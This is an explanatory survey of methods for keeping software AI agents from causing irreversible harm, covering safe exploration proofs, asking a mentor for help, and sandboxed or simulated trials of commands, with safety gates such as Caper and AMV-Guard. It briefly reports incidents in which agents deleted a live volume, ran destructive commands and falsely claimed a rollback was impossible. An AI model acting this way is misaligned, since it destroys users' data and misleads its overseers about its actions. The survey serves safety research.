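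The 98% safety guarantee in the table applies to each planning step separately. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) points out that Moldovan and Abbeel don't guarantee safety jointly over all steps. If each of 15,000 steps is allowed a 2% chance of failure, the union bound on the chance of any failure is far above 100%, so it can't guarantee any level of safety for the whole run.

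### Expanding a safe set

Turchetta and colleagues obtained a safety guarantee for the whole run by assuming that danger increases gradually. Their agent knows where each action leads but doesn't know the safety value r(s) of each state s. It must stay in states where r(s) is at least a threshold h, and it can take a noisy measurement of r in the state it is visiting.

It begins in a *safe set*, a group of states that someone has already established to be safe and among which it can move freely. The assumption of gradual danger is that r is *Lipschitz continuous*:

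|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L × d(s, s′),

where d is the distance between two states and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. The agent also needs a lower bound l(s) on the safety of each state. This comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a function at unmeasured points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

The algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats four steps:

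1. It certifies a new state s if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.
2. It admits the certified state to the safe set only if the agent can step into it from the set and get back through certified states.
3. Among the safe states where a good measurement could certify something new, it picks the one with the most uncertain safety value.
4. The agent travels there by the shortest safe route, takes a measurement and updates the bounds.

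Suppose the safety value of the agent's current state has a lower bound of 0.8, with L = 0.5 and h = 0.5. The rule certifies every state at a distance d where 0.8 − 0.5d ≥ 0.5, so d can be at most 0.6. A state 0.4 away must have a safety value of at least 0.6. At a distance of 0.6, the guaranteed value falls to 0.5, and the agent can't certify anything further out until it measures again. If it moves to that edge and its measurements raise the lower bound there to 0.7, it can certify all states within 0.4 of its new position. With L = 5, it could have certified only states within 0.06 of its starting point.

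The second step of the algorithm deals with traps. A crater floor may be flat and therefore safe to stand on, but a rover that can't climb the crater wall can't get out.

The proof of safety is by induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every state in the current set is safe, and that a state z in the set certifies a new state s. Then

h ≤ l(z) − L × d(s, z) ≤ r(z) − L × d(s, z) ≤ r(s).

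The left inequality is the admission rule. The middle one holds because the true value r(z) is at least its lower bound, and the right one follows from Lipschitz continuity. The new state is therefore safe, and the same argument applies to the next expansion.

The proof is probabilistic only because any of the lower bounds could be wrong. Turchetta and colleagues make the bounds wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they are all correct for every state and every round of measurement. If δ is 5%, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever entering an unsafe state, however many steps it takes. They also prove that the agent eventually finds the whole region it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

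Such wide bounds are expensive. The lower bound lies √βₜ standard deviations below the prediction, where

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ).

Here t is the number of measurements, B limits how irregular the safety function may be, and γₜ is the most information that t measurements could provide. With δ = 0.05, t = 100 and γₜ as low as 1, the bound is more than 360 standard deviations below the prediction, so an agent that relied on it would hardly move.

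In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 instead, which puts the bound about 1.4 standard deviations below the prediction. Even if the statistical model is right, the true value at a given state has about an 8% chance of being below that bound. They also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process, without using L. So the experiment tests a practical variant of the algorithm that the guarantee doesn't cover.

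The simulated rover explored a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. It could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm set the limit at 25°. Over 525 rounds it explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early, and one that ignored slopes attempted an unsafe move at the edge of the crater. A third version kept both conditions but didn't look for states that could enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The researchers had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good coverage.

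Exploring the entire safe region is wasteful if the task needs only a small part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) turns the method into an add-on for a learner that has no safety protection. The learner proposes a decision, which goes ahead if it is in the safe set. Otherwise, the add-on takes measurements at safe points nearby until it can certify the proposal or rule it out. This arrangement looks well suited to a language model that proposes tool calls, provided there are safe points nearby to measure.

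### A cheaper way to estimate safety

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, that keeps the rules for admission and return but estimates safety from a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ. It stores running totals for each state and updates only those near the latest measurement, so the time per update does not grow with the number of measurements.

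The error of this estimate is at most Lλ plus a noise term. The noise term shrinks as measurements accumulate, but Lλ does not, because it comes from averaging over neighbours whose true values differ. With the settings Murali and colleagues used on a grid of 400 cells (L = 0.08, λ = 1, a noise level of 0.04 and δ = 0.05), the error bound is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100. The same induction then shows that the agent stays safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof still assumes known transitions, a safe starting set and a correct value of L.

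On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds and had no safety violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one. Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the earlier method. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, and they describe a sixth of these as unsafe. Without an explanation of that count, their claim to find nearly three times as many safe states is hard to accept.

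The timings, a separate measurement, agree with the grid tests, but they cover only computing time. The algorithm needs more rounds of exploration than the competing algorithm, which matters if each round is an action in the real world. The Mars test also reused the value of L from the randomly generated grids, but the guarantee holds only if L is correct for the terrain.

### Learning how the world works as well

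SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its agent knows the cost function but has to learn how its actions change the world. It expands a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states.

After each episode, ActSafe works out which models of the world are still plausible given the data. For each policy it computes P(π), the highest expected cost under any of those models. It then admits a new policy π if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

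P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D measures how much the cost could differ between the two policies. The rule has the same form as the one for states, with a known bound and an allowance for distance. During the first phase, the agent chooses the safe policy that will teach it most about the world. Later it chooses the one that promises the most reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent tries during learning has an expected cost within the budget. A single episode can still exceed the budget, because the limit applies to the average cost. The proof requires a starting set of safe policies, dynamics that change smoothly with the state and action, and a model whose uncertainty estimates are reliable.

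On two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties over ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with its best-estimate model instead of the worst plausible one did incur penalties, as did an existing exploration method with no safety limit. Because it was more cautious, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either of them.

The version for simulated robots that steer by camera is further from the theory. It replaces the calibrated model with several neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. It also begins with 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations carry no penalty, because randomly initialised networks contain no information about safety. After that, it broke the cost limit much less than three competing methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. The warm-up makes up less than 5%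 of the data, and As and colleagues compare it to data collection under supervision. For an agent with access to a live database, the warm-up would be the most dangerous part of training.

### Do the assumptions hold for a software agent?

These experiments used rovers, grids and simulated machines. Of the assumptions behind them, a software agent meets only the first with any ease.

A company can often provide a safe starting set by giving an agent a read-only account, an empty folder or a list of commands that engineers have already checked. But the set must actually be safe, and an agent can be mistaken about this, as the PocketOS agent was when it believed it was working in staging. An agent also learns little about which deletions are harmless from knowing that reading a table is harmless. To expand beyond the starting set, it must assume that similar actions are similarly safe.

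That assumption fails for text commands. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 40` and `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id > 40` differ by one character, but the first deletes a single customer and the second could delete nearly the whole table. If their safety values are 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.5 and the distance is the number of changed characters, then L must be at least 1. Even if the agent knows that the harmless command has a safety value of exactly 1, the rule certifies only commands within half a character of it. No other command is that close, so the agent stays safe but learns nothing. If someone sets L to 0.1 so that the agent can explore, the rule gives the destructive command a safety value of at least 0.9 and certifies it.

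Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety function as a case where safe exploration without prior knowledge is impossible. A command's text also doesn't fully determine whether it is safe, since the same command can be harmless in a test system and disastrous in the live one. A rover on a 20° slope can measure how close it is to its limit, whereas a successful shell command rarely shows how close it came to destroying something.

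The most promising reply is to measure the distance between commands by their effects, such as how many rows they change, instead of by their characters. The two deletions are then far apart, but the agent has to know a command's effect before it acts, for example by counting the matching rows first or running the command in a sandbox. A count would have caught the stray `>`, but not a cascade that deletes orders in another table.

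Another reply is to redesign the tools so that harm does grow gradually. A deletion tool could accept a maximum number of records, and the agent could delete one, check the rest of the database, then try ten. In the example of the duplicate customers, the first deletion would delete one customer's orders, which someone could restore from a backup, and the check would expose the cascade before it reached thousands. Similar limits work for payments and the number of people who receive an email. They don't help when the smallest action does all the damage, such as publishing a password.

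Designers can instead permit only commands on a fixed list, so the agent doesn't have to generalise between commands. That works, but people then have to supply the knowledge the agent was supposed to gain by exploring. Asking a mentor still requires the agent to judge similarity, since the agent in the proof by Plaut and colleagues decides when to ask based on how closely the present state resembles earlier ones.

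The dynamics are known in some parts of a computer system. For example, an engineer can predict what a file copy does inside an isolated folder. But the agent didn't know about the cascade setting in the example or the undocumented scope of PocketOS's token, and other people keep changing a live system while the agent works. Without a correct model, the agent can only guess whether it has a way back, as the return condition requires. ActSafe suits software better in one respect, because a company can usually say which outcomes count as disasters even if it can't predict what causes them. But its proof assumes that small changes in an action have small effects, and the deletion commands violate this assumption too.

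Calibrated uncertainty is the hardest assumption to check. SafeMDP needs its bounds to be right at every state and in every round simultaneously, including the rare states where a mistake matters most. A language model's confidence has no such guarantee. Replit's agent said that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. Engineers can compare a model's stated confidence with its record on past tasks, but confidence that matches the record on average can still be far off on an unusual task or under attack. Running several models and stopping when they disagree, as ActSafe does with its networks, catches some of these errors. It fails when the models share a false belief. At PocketOS, for example, several models might all have believed that a token for managing web domains could do nothing else, and agreed to use it.

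## Can an agent ask for help instead of experimenting?

An agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking one question, provided that whoever answers knows where each action leads. It could avoid many other traps by asking before every action, but the person answering would then be doing the agent's job. To be useful, the agent has to ask rarely and stay safe between questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is possible, but under assumptions that would be hard for a software agent to meet.

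### The mentor and the two goals

Their agent acts in an MDP that may contain traps, and nobody resets it after a mistake. At each step it can ask a *mentor*, a person or system that demonstrates what to do in the current state. The mentor gives no reasons and doesn't evaluate the agent's own ideas. If the database agent asked the employee what to do about 4,000 suspected duplicates, the answer might be a query that counts the orders attached to them. The agent never sees its reward, so it learns only from these answers.

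Over a run of T steps, the agent should have little regret, which here means

E[mentor's total reward] − E[agent's total reward],

where both start from the same state and then go their own ways. Regret must grow more slowly than T, which brings the average shortfall per step towards zero. The agent should also become self-sufficient, so the number of questions must grow more slowly than T too. The mentor can be imperfect, since the agent only has to do about as well as the mentor would.

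### Carrying advice over to similar states

An agent that meets a new state at nearly every step can ask rarely only if old answers remain useful. Plaut and colleagues assume that they do, and call this *local generalization*. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let πᵐ(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for any other state s′,

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L × d(s, s′),

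where d is the distance between the states and L is a constant. If L = 0.5 and the states are 0.02 apart, borrowing the mentor's answer from s′ adds at most one percentage point to the risk in s. SafeMDP's assumption compared the safety of two states. This one compares two actions in the same state.

The algorithm combines a *default learner*, which tries to predict the mentor, with a rule for when to ask. At each step:

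1. The learner proposes an action. It keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, each with a weight, and picks an action with probability equal to the total weight of the policies that favour it.
2. The agent looks through its record of earlier questions for states where the mentor chose this same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If that distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the answer to its record.
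4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. At a small random share of steps, the agent also asks as a spot check. Every policy on the list that would have answered differently loses about 63% of its weight relative to the others.

The agent acts alone only if the mentor has chosen the proposed action in a similar state. If the learner proposes a deletion and the mentor's only answers in similar states were to count the orders first, the agent asks. Oddly, when a spot check in a familiar state contradicts the proposal, the published algorithm still takes the proposed action and uses the mentor's answer only for learning. The proof still holds, but a practical version would presumably follow the mentor's answer.

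### Why the total risk has to vanish

Learning theory usually requires only that the average regret per step goes to zero, which is too weak to rule out disasters. Suppose an agent's risk of disaster at each step of a T-step run is 1/√T. As T grows, this risk goes to zero, but the chance of at least one disaster during the run goes to one. In a run of a million steps, for example, the risk per step is only 0.1%, but a disaster is practically certain.

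Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total risk in excess of the mentor's to go to zero. They define μ at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The product of these values is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, even if the steps are not independent.

Risk still accumulates during any one run, but the total is lower when the planned run is longer, because the agent uses a smaller ε and is stricter about which states count as familiar.

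The bound on the total added risk is the product of two limits. The learner limits how many wrong actions the agent proposes, and the rule for asking ensures that each one it takes adds at most L × ε. Suppose one number describes each state and T is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 wrong proposals and ε is 0.001, so the bound is about 0.03 × L.

### The mentor must be predictable

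The agent can limit its mistakes only if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. It must belong to a class of policies that the agent knows and that has limited complexity, measured by a number d. For example, rules of the form "delete if the command affects fewer than x rows" have d = 1 on one standard measure, the VC dimension. With that measure, the proof also requires that the states aren't too concentrated in any small region. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes this condition but rules out even these threshold rules.

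In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that without such a limit, any agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible states, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into many sections. Each section has its own correct action, which reveals nothing about the correct action in any other section.

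Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has no answer for at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time. Local generalization keeps the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess down to 1/40,000, but with about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

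Local generalization is also necessary. Without it, a wrong action can be fatal even in a state very close to one the agent has asked about, so even a learner that makes very few mistakes will eventually make a fatal one.

### Three reductions

The 2025 proof uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first reduction takes a learner that normally sees the correct answer after every step and shows it only the answers from the spot checks. If the agent checks k of the T steps, the bound on its mistakes over the whole run is T/k times the bound for the k checked steps. With about 32,000 checks in a million steps, that factor is about 32.

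By adding the rule about unfamiliar states, the second reduction turns any learner that makes few enough mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.

The third reduction extends the safety result to reward without changing the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the part from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the part from choosing worse actions in those states. To bound the first part, they let μ stand for the probability of reaching certain states instead of the probability of avoiding catastrophe. They can do this because the agent never observes μ, so the earlier bound holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization. The regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk. Since that bound goes to zero, regret grows more slowly than T.

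This step also assumes that an action borrowed from a similar state leads to nearly the same next states as the mentor's own action would.

### How many questions?

If n numbers describe each state, the agent asks on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions over T steps. The share of steps at which it asks is therefore on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)). The bound on its total added risk is proportional to this same factor, labeled "risk factor" in the table below. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

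| Numbers describing a state (n) | Questions in a million steps | Risk factor | Length of run needed to bring the factor down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 10⁴ steps |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 10⁶ steps |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 | 10²² steps |
| 100 | 934,000 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² steps |

The cause is the "curse of dimensionality". The agent has to ask about enough states that any state it reaches is near one of them, and the number needed grows exponentially with n. Language models represent text as lists of thousands of numbers, and with n = 1,000, the formula already implies that the agent asks at more than 99% of its steps. Even with n = 1, the formula gives 178 questions in a short run of 1,000 steps.

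The omitted factors loosen the bounds further. With d = 1, the logarithm alone multiplies the risk factor by about 14, giving 0.44 for n = 1 and 7.4 for n = 10. The second value is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound on the number of questions also depends on the nth power of the distance between the two most dissimilar states. When n = 10, doubling that distance multiplies this part of the bound by 1,024, which takes the bound far above a million questions in a million steps.

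These are worst-case upper bounds for one algorithm, so a real agent might need far fewer questions. Situations in database work may vary in only a handful of ways that matter, even if their text has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own questions. A company could use its logs of commands that engineers ran and checked as these examples.

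Their algorithm is also too slow to run, because its list of candidate policies can contain up to (41 × T)ᵈ entries, or about 10⁷⁶ for a million steps and d = 10. They say it isn't ready for practical use.

### Earlier guarantees

Earlier work needed fewer questions in theory, but assumed that the agent knew more or could get better help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses that it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that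 action under one of them, the agent lets the advisor act instead.

For a planning horizon of a million steps, the bounds are about 32 delegations and a total regret of about 32,000, again ignoring constants. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so an agent with a safe but mediocre advisor can eventually outperform that advisor. However, both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With ten hypotheses, both are about 32 times larger, which makes the regret bound as large as the total reward available. Kosoy's method also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

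*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) studies a different kind of help. The agent names a policy and receives a *roll-out*, a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy. In a large class of MDPs with traps, regret over T steps grows in proportion to √T, and the number of steps in the roll-outs grows in proportion to log T. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. Plaut and colleagues (2024) object that these bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of roll-outs grow as fast as T. The method also assumes a finite number of states and a source of help that can show what a policy would do without carrying it out.

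*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the weakest assumptions about the world. Its agent can start with infinitely many models of the world, as long as they can be put in a numbered list and the true one is among them. What happens next may depend on the agent's entire history. At each step, the agent takes its most probable models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor's policy looks likely to do better than that worst-case result.

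In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation, and its chance of asking for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. If nobody has yet deleted the live database, the agent probably won't either, even if its designers never thought to forbid this. However, the designers need to choose a set of models and a level of pessimism that suit the kind of event they want to prevent. The guarantee also no longer applies once the event has happened, even if it was the mentor who deleted the database. The performance results don't include a rate of convergence, so they don't bound the number of questions in a run of a given length. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable in general.

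### Robots that ask to be rescued

In these proofs, the agent asks before it acts. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots that ask afterwards, when they are stuck. For example, a robot arm may knock a mug out of reach and need a person to put it back. Normally someone has to watch the robot to notice this. The paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the robot can still get back from its current state. When that probability falls below 50%, the robot requests a reset. During training, states it can't get back from also earn a lower reward than any other state, so the robot learns to avoid them.

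A person has to label examples for the classifier, but only has to check a few steps of each recorded run. Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck until someone helps, so the person can find when it got stuck by checking the midpoint of the run, then the midpoint of the half in which it got stuck, and so on. For a run of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 checks.

The robots learned to place a mug on a table with 80 resets and to insert a peg with 124, about one reset for every 25,000 steps. Requests became rarer as training went on. A running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets. In a maze with trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, while two existing safety methods needed a label for every state. These results are averages over five training runs per task.

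One competing method, which had no way to ask early, used only ten resets on the table tasks but made no meaningful progress, so fewer requests were not always better. PAINT's classifier learned a cruder distinction than intended. In the maze, it labelled the route to the goal as safe and everywhere else as a trap, including places the robot could easily have left. This helped by keeping the robot on the route, but it would get in the way if the robot's task changed.

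PAINT learns to recognise traps by falling into them, which is acceptable only if someone can always get the agent out. A dropped mug is R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, because recovery needs another person. PAINT offers little protection against R4 actions, such as publishing a password, because a request for help comes too late. In the maze, the robot also learned better when it moved at random after getting stuck, because it saw more of the trench, but a software agent that has damaged a database should not issue random commands.

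Xie and colleagues note that if traps appear only late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as safe, which would delay the next request for help. They did not test PAINT on real robots.

### When the mentor is wrong or tired

All of these methods depend on someone giving good answers. The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues is relative to the mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor's policy carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster at each step, the mentor alone would almost certainly cause one within a million steps, and a guarantee of matching the mentor's safety would be worthless.

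Plaut and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest that "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". They add that even when the mentor is fallible, the bounds still limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

It may also be safer for an agent to ask mentors what they would do, as the theory assumes, than to ask them to approve an action it has proposed. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have come up with themselves. Grigorev let his agent run `terraform destroy` because it sounded logical, but he might never have suggested it if the agent had asked what he would do next.

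Fatigue is harder to fit into the theory, which treats the mentor as a fixed policy that gives the same answer in the same state no matter how many questions came before. At one minute each, 32,000 questions would take a person 13 working weeks, and 534,000 would take more than four years. If the mentor's attention slips under that load, the risk of a wrong answer rises with the number of questions, and the proof no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available. They propose studying agents that learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as someone might after food poisoning, but their model doesn't include this.

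### Recognising an unfamiliar state

The agent also has to know when to ask, and the proof assumes that it can measure the distance between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues argue that this is less demanding than it sounds, because the agent only needs the distance to the nearest relevant state it has asked about. It doesn't need to know L or build a full description of its situation. They compare measuring this distance to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and concede that building one remains a major open problem.

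In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the local generalization assumption would fail for a distance based on size. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The assumption would then hold, but only if the agent already knows that something important changes at 3 mm.

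This problem is worse for a software agent, because the proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Suppose a mentor has shown the agent that deleting a broken volume in staging is fine. If the agent later encounters the live volume and nothing in the text it reads distinguishes the two, the measured distance between the two states is close to zero. The agent will treat the new state as familiar and delete the live volume without asking.

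## Can an agent test an action before taking it for real?

A mentor can only share what they know. If the employee in the duplicate-customer example had forgotten about the cascade setting, asking them would not have saved the orders, but a trial deletion on a copy of the database would have exposed the problem. But a trial can only expose problems that the copy reproduces, and every kind of trial leaves something out.

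| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The program's own list of what it would do | The actual execution | Effects missing from the list |
| Copy of the system | Code, settings and some data | Usually live connections, recent changes and real users | Harm that travels through a missing connection |
| Isolated sandbox | Real execution on the agent's own files | Outside services | What those services would do in response |
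| Emulated tool | A language model's guess at the output | The tool's code and the system's true state | Anything peculiar to this system that the model doesn't know |
| Learned world model | Patterns in recorded actions and results | Situations absent from the records | Effects of actions that nobody has tried |

### Dry runs and copies

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command whose text doesn't show what it will do. `make clean` runs whatever commands a project's Makefile lists under "clean", so it deletes temporary files in one software project but the source code and the project's entire history in another. A dry run, `make -n clean`, would show the difference because it prints the commands without running them. But if the Makefile calls a script, the dry run prints only the script's name.

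Databases allow a more realistic trial. The agent can open a transaction, delete the customers, count the remaining orders and then roll back the transaction. This would expose the cascade. However, the affected rows stay locked during the trial, which can hold up other users. Running the trial on a separate copy of the system avoids that problem.

Suppose the database agent now knows about the cascade. In a copy of the database loaded with last night's data, it moves each order to the customer record it intends to keep, then deletes 3,000 duplicate records. The number of orders stays the same and all the company's tests pass.

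The live system also has a background program that cancels deleted customers' subscriptions through an outside payment company. The engineers left this program out of the copy so that no test could cancel a real subscription. When the agent repeats the deletion on the live database, several hundred customers lose subscriptions they have paid for. Restoring the customer table won't bring the subscriptions back, because the payment company holds those records.

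Repeating the trial on the copy would not have helped, because every repetition would omit the same program. Trying the deletion on the live database and rolling it back would also have missed the problem if the program reacts only once deletions are final. The engineers could instead have kept the program in the copy and connected it to a fake payment service, which would have recorded several hundred cancellations.

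### Running each command in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a command really runs but should not be able to affect anything outside. Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that gives every shell command a trial of this kind:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment that holds the agent's files.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records file changes, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
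3. It condenses the recording into a report of at most 8 kilobytes, about 99% smaller than the original.
4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of software projects in which a careless agent can leak, delete or weaken something. Harm occurred in 6.7% of the tasks under Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. The team also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these under Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% under the other systems.

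Each of the 102 tasks had a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked one of the twins, while systems that judged commands by their text blocked dangerous commands and their twins alike. When Wu and colleagues gave the approving model predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but the number of wrongly blocked commands did not. Observed effects reduced both, which is good evidence for running a command to see its effects instead of predicting them.

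The results come from one run per task, and Wu and colleagues designed the second benchmark themselves. They also corrected SABER's scoring, although Caper had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring too. Caper depends on the approving model's judgement when a command causes harm later, for example by installing a script that runs at the next startup.

Switching off the network also hides some behavior. Caper can report that a script read a password file and tried to connect to an outside address, but if the script stops when the connection fails, the trial won't show what it would have done next. Allowing the connection would reveal more, but the sandbox can't undo anything the script sends out. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a fast system for saving and restoring sandboxes, notes that restoring one does not undo a write to a remote database. Tether, a monitor that uses formal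 rules and is covered in a later section, also runs each action in a sandbox before judging it.

### Letting a model imagine the result

Some actions are too risky or expensive to run even in a sandbox. ToolEmu, a system from 2024, used a language model to simulate the tool by writing a plausible result for each call. This can reveal whether an agent would take a dangerous action. But as Wu and colleagues point out, the result is the model's prediction of what the tool would do. If a model simulated deleting the duplicates, its output would probably list 3,000 deleted rows and not mention subscriptions.

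*SWE-World* (2026), a system for training coding agents, uses trained models to emulate only the execution of code. The agent reads and edits files in a real file system, because a model might invent files or their contents and mislead the agent.

A *world model* predicts how an action will change the state, so an agent can use one to look several steps ahead. *R-WoM* (2025) describes a procedure in which the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts what would follow each over k steps, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward. A world model can also screen an action the agent has already chosen. *DreamGuard* (2026) does this by predicting a compact summary of the next state, rather than the full text of the next screen or output, and estimating the risk from that summary.

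Prediction errors accumulate as the agent looks further ahead. Choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome makes the problem worse, since some plans look good only because of the model's mistakes.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found a gap between simulated and real results in Diplomacy, a board game in which several players move at once. An agent planned its moves using a language model to simulate the game, and the researchers then replayed the plans in the real game. When the model didn't know the other players' moves, the plans looked more successful than they turned out to be. The models also misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken, which a cautious agent needs to predict before it acts. A live database poses a similar problem because other people change it while the agent is planning.

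Even a good prediction helps only if the agent acts on it. *SafePred* (2026) reports that predictions from strong commercial models improved the safety and task success of computer-using agents, while weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for serious risk. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), however, cites earlier findings that agents rarely consult a world model, or misread its predictions when they do, and that forcing them to simulate each action does not consistently help.

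### Checking a fact before acting on it

Sometimes the agent is uncertain about the present, so it can check the current state instead of predicting the future. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a driver changing lanes, who should look at the blind spot rather than rely on a simulation in which it may be empty. At PocketOS, the agent could have checked which environment used the volume before deleting it.

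Checking everything is slow, however, and how much checking makes sense depends on the action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that remembers a shipping address from an earlier session. The address may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for something valuable.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the address is out of date. Declining to ship costs 1 unit, checking costs 0.1, and the check gives the right answer 95% of the time. The expected costs are then:

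| Cost of shipping to the wrong address | Ship without checking | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.2** | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | **0.43** | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.1 | **1** |

In the top row, the agent would ship regardless of the check's result, so the check is wasted. In the middle row, the result can change the decision. In the bottom row, a 1.3% chance of error remains even after the check confirms the address. The expected loss from that risk is 1.3 units, more than the loss from declining, so the agent should decline without checking. With these numbers, checking is the best choice when a mistake loses between about 1.7 and 67 units.

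Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a gate between the agent's plan and its execution. For each action, the gate lists the facts the action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. They tested it in two simulated environments, deliberately making some of the agent's memories out of date.

| Environment and rule | Cases where the gate let a harmful action through | Cases where an approved action went ahead | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
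|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, never check | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 | 73.9% |
| AppWorld, never check | 18.9% | 100% | 0 | 35.5% |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 37.4% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 57.4% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

In ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard caused less harm than checking everything, at a lower checking cost. Checking everything probably did worse because some facts couldn't be checked and some checks gave wrong answers, and in those cases the agent needs to be able to decline. A simpler version that uses the same information but doesn't adapt its checks also caused no harm, but its checking cost averaged 1.84 and it allowed only 38.8% of cases to go ahead.

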